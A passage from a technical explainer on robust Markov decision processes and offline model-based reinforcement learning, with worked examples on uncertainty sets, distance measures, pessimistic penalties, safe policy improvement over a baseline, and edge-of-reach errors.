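A computer can solve the equation by starting with any guess for the values, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Suppose two guesses differ by at most €50 in any state. Under any single model, the averages of the next state's value then differ by at most €50, so the lowest averages across the models do too. Choosing the best action can't widen this gap, and the discount factor of 0.9 reduces it to at most €45. Because the gap shrinks like this every round, all guesses converge on the same solution, and after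 44 rounds less than 1% of the initial error is left. With a discount factor of 0.99, this takes 459 rounds.

If the true model is in the set, the policy's true value can't be below €700, because €700 is the policy's lowest value across all models in the set. For sets built from random data, Grand-Clément shows that the policy achieves at least its worst-case value with a probability no lower than the probability that the set contains the true model. Each of the owner's two intervals holds with about 95% confidence, so both hold with at least about 90% confidence.

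Searching through many plans doesn't weaken this guarantee. A planner that uses certainty equivalence tends to pick plans whose value its model overestimates, but no plan's worst-case value is an overestimate as long as the set contains the true model. Ramani proves a similar guarantee for problems with infinitely many states, using sets centred on the observed frequencies. With a suitable radius, the chosen plan's true value also approaches the optimum as data accumulate.

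The owner's robust policy is also the ordinary best policy for one model, the one with risks of 10% and 3%. Grand-Clément proves that such a model exists under the conditions discussed below. An engineer should look at this model before trusting the plan, because if it is absurdly unrealistic, the set is too wide.

The guarantee covers only average reward, but the relative who depends on the car needs a 75% chance of a year without a breakdown. Under the models in this set, that chance could be as low as 0.97¹², or 69%, so the owner can't certify that this requirement is met, even though the true chance is 78%.

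### What nature can choose separately

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the set of models includes every combination of the transition probabilities permitted for each state and action. Researchers call such a set rectangular by state and action. The owner's set is an example, because any risk from 0% to 10% for driving on can go with any risk from 1% to 3% for servicing. In a set that is rectangular by state, the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked, but those for different states can still be combined freely.

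A model's errors in different states are often linked. For example, a floor has roughly the same friction everywhere, but a rectangular set lets friction vary independently from place to place, so the worst case can be a floor that is slippery wherever the robot brakes and sticky wherever it has to slide a box.

Grand-Clément gives an example with three states in which a link is valuable. From the start state, each of two actions leads to a good state, which earns 1, or a bad state, which earns 0. The agent then returns to the start state. The set contains only two models. In one, the first action leads to the good state and the second to the bad state, and in the other the destinations are swapped.

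A stationary policy chooses in the same way on every visit. The best one tosses a coin each time, so it reaches the good state half the time in either model. With γ = 0.9, it guarantees

½ × γ/(1 − γ²) = 2.37.

An agent with a memory can toss the coin once, see where it ends up, and work out which model is true. From then on it always reaches the good state, which guarantees

γ × (½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)) = 4.29.

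Knowing the true model from the start would give 4.74, so learning recovers most of the difference.

This set is already rectangular by state, because only the start has uncertain transitions. But the standard theory also requires the set to be convex, which means it includes every mixture of its models. One mixture is a model in which both actions lead to the good state half the time. The agent has nothing to learn in that model, and no policy can earn more than 2.37 there, so the guarantee falls back to 2.37. If the set is rectangular by state and action, it also includes a model in which both actions always lead to the bad state. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The engineer knew that one of the two actions always works, but a set of this kind cannot represent that knowledge.

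Learning also stops helping if nature can choose new transition probabilities at every step, as in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026). The result of the first visit then gives no information about the next one, even when the set contains only two models.

### Why the theory needs rectangular sets

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case performance of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. In the proof, the worst-case model keeps the agent away from the only rewarding state for as long as possible, and the delay can reach its theoretical limit only if such a route exists. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026)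 adds that approximating the worst-case performance is also NP-hard. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), so is finding the best policy for general sets of models, even convex ones.

The best policy may also depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, two states share an unknown number p between 0 and 1, and only the first reward counts. In the first state, the agent's best action earns 1 − p on average. In the second, the agent can take 0 or gamble for an average of 2p − 1. An agent that knows it will start in the second state should take the 0, because p might be 0 and the gamble would then lose 1 on average. But if a coin toss decides where it starts, it should gamble half the time when it starts in the second state. It then earns ¼ on average whatever p is, because a higher p lowers its reward in the first state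 and raises the gamble's average reward in the second. If it always took the 0 in the second state, it would earn nothing on average when p is 1.

Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex set of models, rectangularity by state is the weakest condition that guarantees one policy will be best from every starting state, whatever the rewards and discount factor. A particular task may still be easy to solve with a set that isn't rectangular, but this can't be relied on in advance.

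Latha and colleagues show that even rectangular problems are as hard to solve exactly as simple stochastic games, for which no fast general algorithm is known. In practice, applying the robust Bellman equation repeatedly gives a good approximation unless the discount factor is very close to 1. The problem gets much harder when the agent can't observe the whole state. Latha and colleagues find that in this case no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can guarantee a given long-run average reward.

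### Choosing the radius

Engineers often define the uncertainty set by its radius, the largest distance from the nominal model that they allow. Suppose an agent can take a risky action that earns 10 with probability p and loses 100 otherwise, or a safe action that earns 2. The risky action earns 110p − 100 on average, so it is better than the safe one only if p is above 0.927. The agent estimates p at 0.95 and uses total variation distance to compare models.

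| Radius | Lowest p in the set | Worst-case value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 4.5 | Risky |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 2.3 | Risky |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | −1 | Safe |

If p is really 0.80, the agent with a radius of 0.02 expects at least 2.3 on average but gets −12, because the true value is outside its set and the guarantee doesn't apply. A radius of 0.05 also excludes the true value, but it is large enough to change the decision. An engineer should therefore compare the radius with the distance to the break-even point, here about 0.023, and check how much evidence supports using a smaller radius than that.

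A statistical method can supply the radius. With the usual normal approximation, about 250 trials with a 95% success rate are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that p is above 0.927. A simpler bound that holds for any probability and any sample size requires about 2,900 trials. The radius also has to grow with the number of states and actions, because the guarantee requires the set to contain the true model for every state and action at once. With 16 states and four actions, keeping the overall confidence at 95% makes each of the 64 intervals about 55% wider.

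These calculations cover only sampling error. If p were 0.80, the chance of seeing 95% successes in 250 trials would be less than one in a billion. An error that large almost certainly means that conditions have changed since the trials or that the trials were unrepresentative. More data typically shrinks the statistical part of Ramani's bound on the loss in a changed environment to zero, but not the part due to the mismatch between the two environments. An engineer who expects a mismatch has to widen the set using knowledge of the domain, such as how much worse the car might run in winter.

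### Choosing the measure of distance

In a total variation set, a small amount of probability can move to any state, even one that has zero probability in the model. In the earlier example, the machine never fails in the model but in truth fails permanently with probability 0.001 at each step. A set of radius 0.001 includes the true model, and the machine's worst-case value over that set is 91, which is also its true value.

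Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an alternative distribution q and the nominal distribution p, it is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero if the two are identical, and infinite if an outcome is possible under q but impossible under p. A KL set around the model without failures therefore contains no model with failures, however large its radius. The machine's worst-case value stays at 100, and the engineer gets a false guarantee. KL sets suit models whose probabilities may be inaccurate but whose list of possible outcomes is complete.

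A simpler set mixes the nominal model with an arbitrary one. In the R-contamination model, which Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026) use in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, nature controls a fraction R of the probability. The worst-case average of the next state's value is

(1 − R) × average under the nominal model + R × value of the worst state.

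If the worst state is worth 0, this is equivalent to multiplying the discount factor by 1 − R. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and an R of 0.05 plans like an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.94.

### A penalty instead of a boundary

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent apply a softer version of the worst-case rule to decision-makers who distrust their own models. Nature can choose any distribution q, but has to pay a penalty θ for each unit of KL divergence from the nominal model. An action's robust value is

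min over q of [average value under q + θ × KL divergence of q] = −θ × log(average of exp(−value/θ) under the nominal model).

A large θ makes it expensive for nature to depart from the model, so the agent trusts the model more.

In the gamble with an estimated p of 0.95 and a penalty of 50, nature raises the chance of failure from 5% to 32%, and the average result falls to −25.4. The divergence is 0.37, so the penalty adds back 50 × 0.37, or 18.5, and the robust value is −6.9. With a penalty of 500, nature raises the chance of failure only to 6.2%, and the robust value is 3.9. The safe action is worth 2 in both cases, so the agent takes the gamble at a penalty of 500 but not at 50, switching at about 145.

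The engineer can judge a penalty by how many trials it would take to distinguish the worst-case chance of failure it produces from 5%. If the chance of failure were 32%, eight trials would typically be enough to favour that figure over 5% by about 20 to 1. An engineer who has already run 250 trials should therefore consider a penalty of 50 far too low. Telling 6.2% from 5% with the same confidence would take about 2,300 trials.

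Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use the link between the penalty and a hard boundary in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. The worst-case value over a KL set of radius δ is the highest value of

robust value at penalty θ − θ × δ

for any θ. A computer can therefore find the worst of infinitely many distributions by searching over a single number.

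The same formula gives a lower limit for any true model: the true average is at least the robust value minus the penalty θ times the true model's divergence from the nominal model. If the true p is 0.80, the divergence is 0.14. With a penalty of 50, the limit is −13.9, close to the true average of −12. With a penalty of 500, it is −66. The guarantee weakens as the divergence grows, but there is no fixed cutoff beyond which it stops applying. To calculate the limit, the engineer still has to know how large the divergence might be, and it is infinite if the true model allows an outcome that the nominal model rules out.

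### The charge of excessive caution

The worst-case rule ignores how likely each model is. In the car example, always servicing is worth €63 more than never servicing if the risk of driving on is 10%, but €95 less if it is 5%. An owner who considered the two figures equally likely would do better on average by never servicing. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* warns that sets rectangular by state and action can produce overly conservative policies, because they allow the worst cases for all actions to occur together.

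Caution can also be self-confirming. An agent that refuses the gamble because the radius of its model set is 0.05 gets no data that would justify a smaller radius.

A set that is too wide can lead the agent to choose the more dangerous option. With a correct model and γ = 0.99, an ordinary planner chooses the earlier machine that earns 0.95 and never fails over the one that earns 1 and fails with a probability of 0.001. If every action is given a total variation radius of 0.05, the worst-case model adds 0.05 to each machine's failure probability, so the real difference of 0.001 hardly matters. The worst-case values are then 16.5 for the machine that can fail and 16.0 for the one that never does, and the robust planner picks the machine that can fail. Both guarantees are true, but they are too low to be useful for comparing the machines. Setting each action's radius according to how much data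 supports that action avoids this problem, and pessimistic methods for learning from fixed datasets use the same idea.

An engineer can also reduce caution by fitting the set to the value function. The guarantee holds as long as the worst-case average value over the set is no higher than the true average, even if the set doesn't contain the true distribution. Suppose an action can lead to any of 1,000 states and the engineer has 10,000 observations of it. By a standard bound, a set needs a total variation radius of about 0.19 to contain the true distribution with 95% confidence, so the worst-case average can be lower than the observed average by up to 19% of the range of values. For a single value function fixed in advance, the observed average is too high by at most 1.2% of that range with the same confidence. But the value function is computed from the same data, so the set has to allow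 for every value function that could have resulted, which adds back some of the caution. Such a set also has to be rebuilt whenever the rewards change.

Another remedy is to exclude models in which every error is at its worst at once. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an estimated 1% risk of failure that might really be 2%. If all ten risks can be 2% together, the plan's chance of success could be as low as 82%. If the engineer knows that the errors add up to at most two percentage points, it is at least 89%, against 90% in the nominal model. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a set with a single error budget for the whole model. It also notes that sets defined through underlying parameters, such as friction in the robot example, tend to be narrower and less conservative. However, general sets make the problem NP-hard again. As a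 compromise, the set can link errors only within each state, or build all the transitions from a few shared factors that vary independently. Both kinds of set still allow efficient computation.

Sets that keep such links also allow the agent to learn, as the three-state example shows. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose beliefs are sets of models, is an attempt to combine learning with worst-case planning in the general case.

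The agent can also keep the set and change the objective. Under minimax regret, it picks the policy whose largest loss, compared with the best policy under the same model, is smallest across the set. In the gamble with a radius of 0.05, p is between 0.90 and 1. The risky action's largest loss is 3, because at p = 0.90 it earns −1 and the safe action earns 2. The safe action's largest loss is 8, at p = 1. An agent that minimises its largest regret therefore chooses the risky action, while the worst-case agent chooses the safe one.

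Minimax regret counts a missed opportunity as heavily as damage, so it doesn't suit an agent that must above all avoid harm. Its choices can also depend on options the agent doesn't choose. Suppose the agent could also bet against the risky action, winning 260 if it fails and losing 20 if it succeeds. This bet earns 8 on average at p = 0.90, which raises the risky action's largest regret to 9. The largest regret is still 8 for the safe action and is 30 for the bet, so the agent now chooses the safe action. Regret is also harder to compute than worst-case value. The best policy to compare with differs from model to model, so the worst case can no longer be found separately for each state.

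### How much data robust planning needs

Recent work has measured how many observations an agent needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy when it knows the radius but has to estimate the nominal model. The answer depends heavily on the shape of the set. Wang and colleagues give formulas for several shapes and compare them with the amount of data needed for ordinary planning, which grows with the cube of the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the formulas give these ratios:

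| Shape of the set | Data needed, relative to ordinary planning |
|---|---|
| Total variation | About one tenth |
| χ² (chi-squared) divergence | 11 to 33 times |
| KL divergence, if the rarest possible transition has a probability of 1% | 11 to 64 times |

The ranges reflect gaps between what researchers have proved necessary and what they have proved sufficient. A radius of 0.1 means a different amount of error for each measure, so the table doesn't show which set is best.

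*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why total variation sets can make learning easier. When nature can send the agent to a bad state at any step, good states lose much of their advantage, so the robust values vary less and the agent needs fewer observations to estimate them. With γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, the robust values span a range of about 9 instead of 100. χ² sets, by contrast, amplify the effect of small errors in the estimated model on the worst case.

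For KL sets, early bounds grew exponentially with the horizon. *ORVIT* (2025) quotes one such bound for learning from a fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues cite and improve on later bounds that depend instead on the probability of the rarest transition, p. They also prove that the problem becomes simpler once the radius exceeds log(1/p), because for each possible outcome the set then includes a model that makes it certain. The agent therefore needs only enough data to see each possible outcome about once. ORVIT's algorithms learn by acting in the environment, without a simulator that can be reset to any state. For χ² sets, the data they need grow in proportion to the radius, as in earlier results for agents with such a simulator.

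All these results concern the best policy for the worst case, which, as Ramani points out, may be far from the best policy for the true environment. To approach the true optimum, an agent has to shrink the radius of its set of models as it collects data, but these studies keep the radius fixed.

### Simulators and neural networks

Because a robot can't list all its states and solve the robust Bellman equation for each one, Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, plan only from the current state. Their method draws possible next states from a learned simulator, then further states from those. It then works backwards, using the worst-case average value over a total variation set of transition probabilities. In two test problems with misspecified dynamics, it had far fewer catastrophic failures and higher returns than the same method without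 the worst case.

The method comes with a guarantee, and the computation needed to achieve it doesn't depend on the number of states but multiplies with every step the agent looks ahead. Suppose there are two actions, γ is 0.9, the radius is 0.1 and the agent accepts an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. By the formula of Shazman and colleagues, the agent would have to draw about 62 million next states for each action, then do the same from each of those states, and so on for 11 steps. No computer can do that, so the experiments are better evidence for the method at practical sizes.

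Robust deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network policy against a simulated opponent or on many variations of a simulator (domain randomization). Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty* that training against an opponent is often unstable and can make policies too cautious. They also argue that domain randomization may waste effort or make policies too cautious, because it gives harmless and harmful variations equal weight.

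Kim and Sreenath's method uses the KL penalty twice. One network predicts how strongly to weight bad outcomes at each step, within a fixed KL budget. The method also runs simulators with different physical parameters and trains more on those in which the current policy does badly. They report that it outperformed earlier robust methods and performed better under dynamics outside the training range.

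An agent also shouldn't simply take the worst of several simulated outcomes, because that allows for far more model error than there was in the gamble. With ten equally likely samples, putting all the weight on the worst one corresponds to a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. In the gamble, the divergence between the true success rate of 0.80 and the estimate of 0.95 was only 0.14.

A policy trained this way has no computed lower limit like the car owner's €700, because neural networks approximate both the values and nature's choices. If each simulator always gives the same result for the same action, reweighting its outcomes changes nothing, so all the variation has to come from differences between simulators. As usual with a KL budget, a failure that none of the simulators can produce gets no weight, however cautious the settings. Before training, the engineer should therefore check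 that at least one simulator can produce each failure that matters.

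## Departing from a trusted policy only where the data support it

An uncertainty set that allows the same error everywhere makes an agent too cautious about familiar actions and possibly not cautious enough about unfamiliar ones. Many agents can tell the two apart. A hospital, for instance, has years of treatment records, produced by following a protocol that gave acceptable results. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on fixed records like these, without trying anything new during training. The agent can then depart from the protocol where the records support a change and follow it everywhere else.

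### What the data cover

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the states and actions that a policy would visit. One measure is the largest ratio of how often the policy would meet a given state and action together to how often the data include that combination. Zhu and colleagues use such a ratio to carry an error bound from one policy to another. If the largest ratio is 20, the bound for the new policy is at most 20 times the bound measured on the old policy's data. If the new policy takes an action that the data never include, the ratio is infinite, and the method gives no finite error bound for that policy, even if the measured error on the data is zero.

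A planner tends to end up in places where the model is wrong because it had little data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One eventually leads to a region that earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a region where every action loses reward. The policy that collected the data almost never took the second action, so the model was trained on very little data from the bad region and happens to assign a reward of 20 to one of its states. If that state makes up one in 10,000 of the recorded steps, the mistake adds only about 0.002 to the average training error, but the best policy in the model takes the second action every time.

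An agent would discover the mistake on its first visit in the real environment, but an offline agent cannot act there until it is deployed.

### A charge for uncertain predictions

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, make the planner pay for relying on doubtful predictions. They replace the reward with

r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where u is an upper limit on the model's one-step error for that state and action, and λ converts error into reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u limits the total variation error, λ is γ/(1 − γ). The agent then plans in the model as usual, but with the penalised rewards.

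The method relies on a sharper version of the simulation lemma. The gap between a policy's value in the model and its true value equals the discounted sum of the one-step errors in value along trajectories the model generates. Each penalty is at least as large as the corresponding error, so a policy's penalised value never exceeds its true value.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so λ is 9 and the discounted steps add up to ten. Each of three policies has a constant predicted reward and a constant error limit:

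| Policy | Predicted reward per step | Error limit u | Value in the model | Total penalty | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current habit | 0.60 | 0.005 | 6.0 | 0.45 | 5.55 |
| Modest change | 0.80 | 0.02 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Untested plan | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

Certainty equivalence picks the untested plan. MOPO picks the modest change, whose true value is at least 6.2 if the error limits are correct.

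A short argument shows how well this choice compares with any other policy π. The chosen policy's true value is at least its penalised value, which is at least the penalised value of π, because the agent chose the highest. The penalised value of π is its value in the model minus its total penalty. Its value in the model is in turn at least its true value minus the same penalty. Therefore

true value of the chosen policy ≥ true value of π − 2 × total penalty of π.

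So a pessimistic agent does at least nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. In the example, the policy it chooses can be at most 0.9 worse than the habit. The limit relative to the untested plan is 18, which guarantees nothing because no policy can be worth more than 10. The pessimistic agent doesn't need an accurate model of policies it will never use, provided it knows where the model is unreliable. An agent that uses certainty equivalence does need one, because overrating a single policy can lead it to choose badly.

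### A halt state for unknown regions

*MOReL* (2020) appeared at the same time and draws a hard line instead. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the steps:

1. Train several models on the same data.
2. For each state and action, measure the largest distance between any two models' predictions of the next state.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, treat that state and action as unknown. In the planning model, taking the action there leads to a halt state with a negative reward, which the agent can never leave.
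4. Plan in this altered model.

With a threshold of 0.05 on the error limits in the table, this method would rule out the untested plan and leave the other two policies unpenalised. Yu, Thomas and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to states the data cover. The softer penalty suits tasks where only average reward matters, but it is less suitable when one of those steps could be irreversible.

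The halt state has to be worse than what would really happen. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant in which the trajectory ends, with a reward of zero from then on. That is pessimistic if real outcomes are worth at least zero. But if a robot loses a point for every second it takes to reach its goal, ending the trajectory stops the losses, so a planner would steer the robot into the unknown region.

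MOReL has a proven bound on its loss, and no offline method can have a better one in the worst case. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also proves a guarantee for a version of MOReL that identifies the known region more simply. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that MOReL's released code omits the halt state and uses a penalty that differs significantly from the published one. MOReL's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence for the method that the bound covers.

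### From the 2020 results to newer ones

Both methods set records in 2020 on tasks where simulated robots learn from fixed recordings. The usual benchmark, D4RL, scores random actions at 0 and an expert at 100. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on 12 D4RL datasets. Averaging the reported scores gives 36 for plain imitation of the recordings, 70 for MOPO and 80 for MOBILE, a later method that also penalises uncertainty.

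MOPO does less well when its recordings already contain good behaviour. On a mixture of mediocre and expert hopping, it scored 82, while MOBILE scored 113. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports the same problem. It says that in theory a well-tuned penalty should produce only safe improvements, but in practice MOPO often fails to match the experts in its own data. A hospital that adopted such a policy would get worse treatment decisions than its best doctors already make.

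### Comparing the new policy with the old one

MOPO's guarantee doesn't rule this out. In the table, the modest change is worth at least 6.2, but the habit could be worth as much as 6.45, so switching might make things worse. An agent that must never do worse than a reference policy has to compare any new policy directly with that reference.

Write J for a policy's true value and Ĵ for its value in the model. The true gain from replacing a reference policy π₀ with a candidate π₁ is

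J(π₁) − J(π₀) = [Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀)] + [J(π₁) − Ĵ(π₁)] − [J(π₀) − Ĵ(π₀)].

The first bracket is the predicted gain. The other two are the model's errors about the two policies, and at worst both count against the candidate. So

true gain ≥ predicted gain − error bound for π₁ − error bound for π₀.

If the predicted gain is 3 and the error bounds add up to 2, the true gain is at least 1 and the agent can accept the candidate. If the predicted gain is 1 with the same bounds, the true gain could be anything from −1 to 3, so the agent keeps the reference policy, having learned only that it needs more evidence. The modest change narrowly fails the test, with a predicted gain of 2 and error bounds that add up to 2.25.

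Adding the two bounds is too strict when both policies depend on the same unknown. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example with two possible models. In one, the candidate earns 11 and the baseline earns 10. In the other, the candidate earns −9 and the baseline earns −10. The candidate is better by 1 in both models, but a test that compares its worst case with the baseline's best case rejects it because −9 is less than 10.

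They propose evaluating both policies in the same model before taking the worst case:

maximise over policies [the lowest value of J(policy) − J(baseline) under any model in the set].

The baseline scores zero by this measure, so the best policy scores at least zero and is safe whenever the true model is in the set. Sometimes the agent has to randomise to get the best score. In another example, one change to the baseline gains 1 in the first model and nothing in the second, while a different change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss gains ½ on average in either model.

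Solving this problem is NP-hard, even for the rectangular sets that make ordinary robust planning easy. It becomes tractable if the agent knows exactly what happens under the baseline, which Petrik and colleagues assume in their practical method. That assumption is reasonable when the baseline produced most of the data, but the guarantee depends on it. They tested the method on a simulated website and on trading energy with a battery. With few samples, planning with the nominal model could perform much worse than the baseline, while their method kept the baseline where the model was poor and improved on it elsewhere.

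Romain Laroche and colleagues made the fallback explicit in 2019 with safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The agent counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the agent copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever action with enough data has the highest value in the model. Suppose the baseline chooses among three drugs 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the records include too few cases of the third. The new policy still prescribes the third drug 20% of the time, and prescribes whichever of the first two has the higher value in the model the other 80%. The agent has to know the baseline's probabilities or estimate them from the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where they are estimated.

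Counting fails when states never repeat exactly, as with camera images. ARMOR, which Mohak Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the joint comparison to neural networks. It trains a world model to make the new policy look as bad as possible relative to the reference, while still fitting the data nearly as well as the best model. It trains the policy to do as well as possible relative to the reference under that world model. If the true model is among those that fit, the resulting policy is no worse than the reference. This holds even when the data don't cover the reference, because ARMOR can always return the reference unchanged.

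### Small steps from the current policy

Delgrange and colleagues consider an agent that keeps collecting data and learns its own compressed description of the state. They limit each policy update by requiring every action's new probability to be less than 1/γ times its old one. The agent then visits no part of the environment much more often than it did in the latest data, so the model's average error on those data is enough to bound its error about the new policy. The true gain is at least the predicted gain minus a term proportional to that average error.

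The permitted steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99, the ratio has to stay below 1.0101, so an action that the agent takes 10% of the time can rise to 10.1% at most. The factor that multiplies the error also grows quickly near the limit. It is 200 for no change, 299 for a ratio of 1.005 and about 1,030 for a ratio of 1.009, and it must still be multiplied by the average length of an episode.

Small steps also guard against a fault in the compressed description. If the current policy does equally well in two different situations, training may merge them, even though an action that is excellent in one may be disastrous in the other. In a small maze designed to cause this error, the standard algorithm PPO merged the two situations and settled at a return of about 4.8, while Delgrange and colleagues' algorithm, DeepSPI, kept them separate and reached about 8.

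On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI outperformed both PPO and PPO with a similar world model attached. These results support the method more than the theorem, because DeepSPI discourages large policy changes instead of forbidding them, and common PPO settings allow probability ratios of 1.1 or 1.2 between the new and old policies. DeepSPI also trained its policy on real play. A variant that trained its policy on trajectories generated by the world model had a lower median score than the other algorithms.

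### Planner or model?

Zhu and colleagues prove that an engineer can't tell from failures alone whether to repair the model or the planner. They split the loss into two parts. The planner's part is the loss that would remain if the same planner had the true model. The rest is the effect of the model's errors, which can be negative because a wrong model sometimes helps a poor planner by accident.

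The proof uses three actions, A, B and C. The model predicts that all three earn nothing. The planner considers only A and B and breaks ties in favour of A, so it always takes A, which does earn nothing. The proof compares two possible worlds, and C would have earned the reward in both. If B would also have earned the reward, the true model would have led the planner to B, so the whole loss is due to the model. If B earns nothing, the planner would still have chosen A with the true model, so the whole loss is due to the planner ignoring C.

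The agent's records are identical in the two worlds, no matter how long the agent runs. The model looks perfect because its prediction for A is always right. Any method that uses these records to decide what is at fault does no better than a coin toss in the worst case.

In 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in one untried action, targeted trials of that action raised the accuracy of diagnosing failures from 50% to 100%. An engineer who retrains a model after every failure without running such trials may be repairing the wrong component.

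### Accept, test or wait

Dual-Frontier, the method Zhu and colleagues built on this result, asks whether one particular change is justified rather than whether the model is good. It calculates

margin = S − B − ξ,

where S is the predicted gain estimated from simulated runs, B bounds the model's error about that gain, and ξ bounds the error from using a limited number of runs. If the margin is positive, the agent makes the change. If S exceeds ξ but the margin isn't positive, the change is promising and the agent collects real data about it. If S doesn't even exceed ξ, the agent waits, since more simulation might remove the apparent gain at no real cost.

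The agent can apply the rule at every step. If the bounds hold in all states at once, an agent that departs from the reference policy only where the margin is positive does at least as well on average as the reference policy, however often it replans.

Zhu and colleagues also let agents keep learning, with equal amounts of real experience, in the small simulated worlds where the rule cut harmful changes from 5.10% to 0.30%. The agents made 44 harmful updates without the rule, 10 with the rule when they spread their tests evenly, and 4 with the rule when they aimed their tests at undecided changes.

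The tool-use tests are closer to current applications. A language model proposed a call to a software tool, a world model called Qwen-AgentWorld suggested a revision, and a rule decided which of the two to use. For an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, success on the function-calling benchmark BFCL was 69% without the world model, 22.5% when the agent always accepted the revision, and 78% with Dual-Frontier.

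These figures are inconsistent, however. The revisions were right on 22.5% of requests, and Dual-Frontier reportedly accepted them on 55.6%. Even if it accepted every correct revision and the agent's own answer was right on all the remaining 44.4%, the success rate could not exceed 66.9%. For the second agent, the same calculation gives a maximum of 68.3%, but the reported success rate is 79.4%. Either some of the numbers are wrong, or the rules weren't choosing between the same two answers, although Zhu and colleagues say they were. The results from the simulated worlds are therefore better evidence for the rule.

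### Errors that the uncertainty estimate misses

Every guarantee so far needs a valid bound on the model's error. Yu, Thomas and colleagues assume one in their theorem, but in their experiments they estimate it heuristically from the variance the model predicts. That variance also rises when the environment is random, so their method may penalize a gamble even when its odds are well known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that methods of this kind now typically use disagreement among several models, to isolate the uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

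Disagreement between models can also fail to reveal errors, because models trained on the same data can share the same mistake. All models fitted to the car owner's logbook, which omits the rattle, predict that servicing raises the risk of a breakdown. They correctly value the owner's habit of servicing on a rattle at €855, but they value never servicing at €929. Switching to never servicing therefore appears to gain €74 when it actually loses €185. With enough records, the statistical error bounds and the penalties both shrink to almost nothing. MOPO, MOReL, SPIBB and ARMOR would all accept the change, because they measure how little data there are and not what the data leave out.

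The strength of the penalty, λ, is another weak point. In theory λ is 99 when γ is 0.99, so an error of one percentage point cancels a step's entire reward. In practice engineers use a different measure of error and tune λ, which gives up the guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal D and found that a λ of 1 worked, but with λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model and made no meaningful progress when evaluated. Finding the right value requires tests outside the model, which offline learning was supposed to avoid.

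### A better model can make the policy worse

Agents can fail even with a perfect model. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged. The uncertainty penalties all correctly became zero, but the agents' average score across nine datasets fell from 97 to 39. On the three datasets with a two-legged walker, scores fell from between 88 and 115 to below 8.

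The cause is the short rollouts that these methods use to limit compounding errors. Suppose each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps. If a state is at least five steps from every recorded state, the agent can reach it only at the end of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call this an edge-of-reach state. Training updates a state's value from what happens next, but the rollout ends there, so the value of an edge-of-reach state stays at whatever the network first produced. Training still uses that value to update the states before it. Because the policy is trained to favor high values, it heads for the states whose values are too high by chance, and the error spreads to earlier states. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states visited eliminated the failure.

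They conclude that uncertainty penalties had been working partly by accident, because models disagree most far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Their method, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate, since the networks differ most where none of them has been trained. It averaged 96 with the true simulator. With learned models, it averaged 77 over the 12 datasets, close to MOBILE's 80. The learned models in this benchmark are very accurate, though, so RAVL alone may not be enough when models are poor, and Sims and colleagues suggest combining it with a penalty on model error. An engineer who upgrades a world model should retest the policy trained on it, even if the new model is better in every respect.

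### Calibration and its limits

An engineer can check an uncertainty score against real outcomes before relying on it. Zhu and colleagues do this with a standard technique called conformal calibration. Suppose the true gains of 99 past proposals are known. The engineer subtracts each proposal's uncertainty score from the actual error in its predicted gain, then takes the 95th smallest of the 99 differences. Adding this number to a new proposal's score gives a limit that the error will exceed at most 5% of the time.

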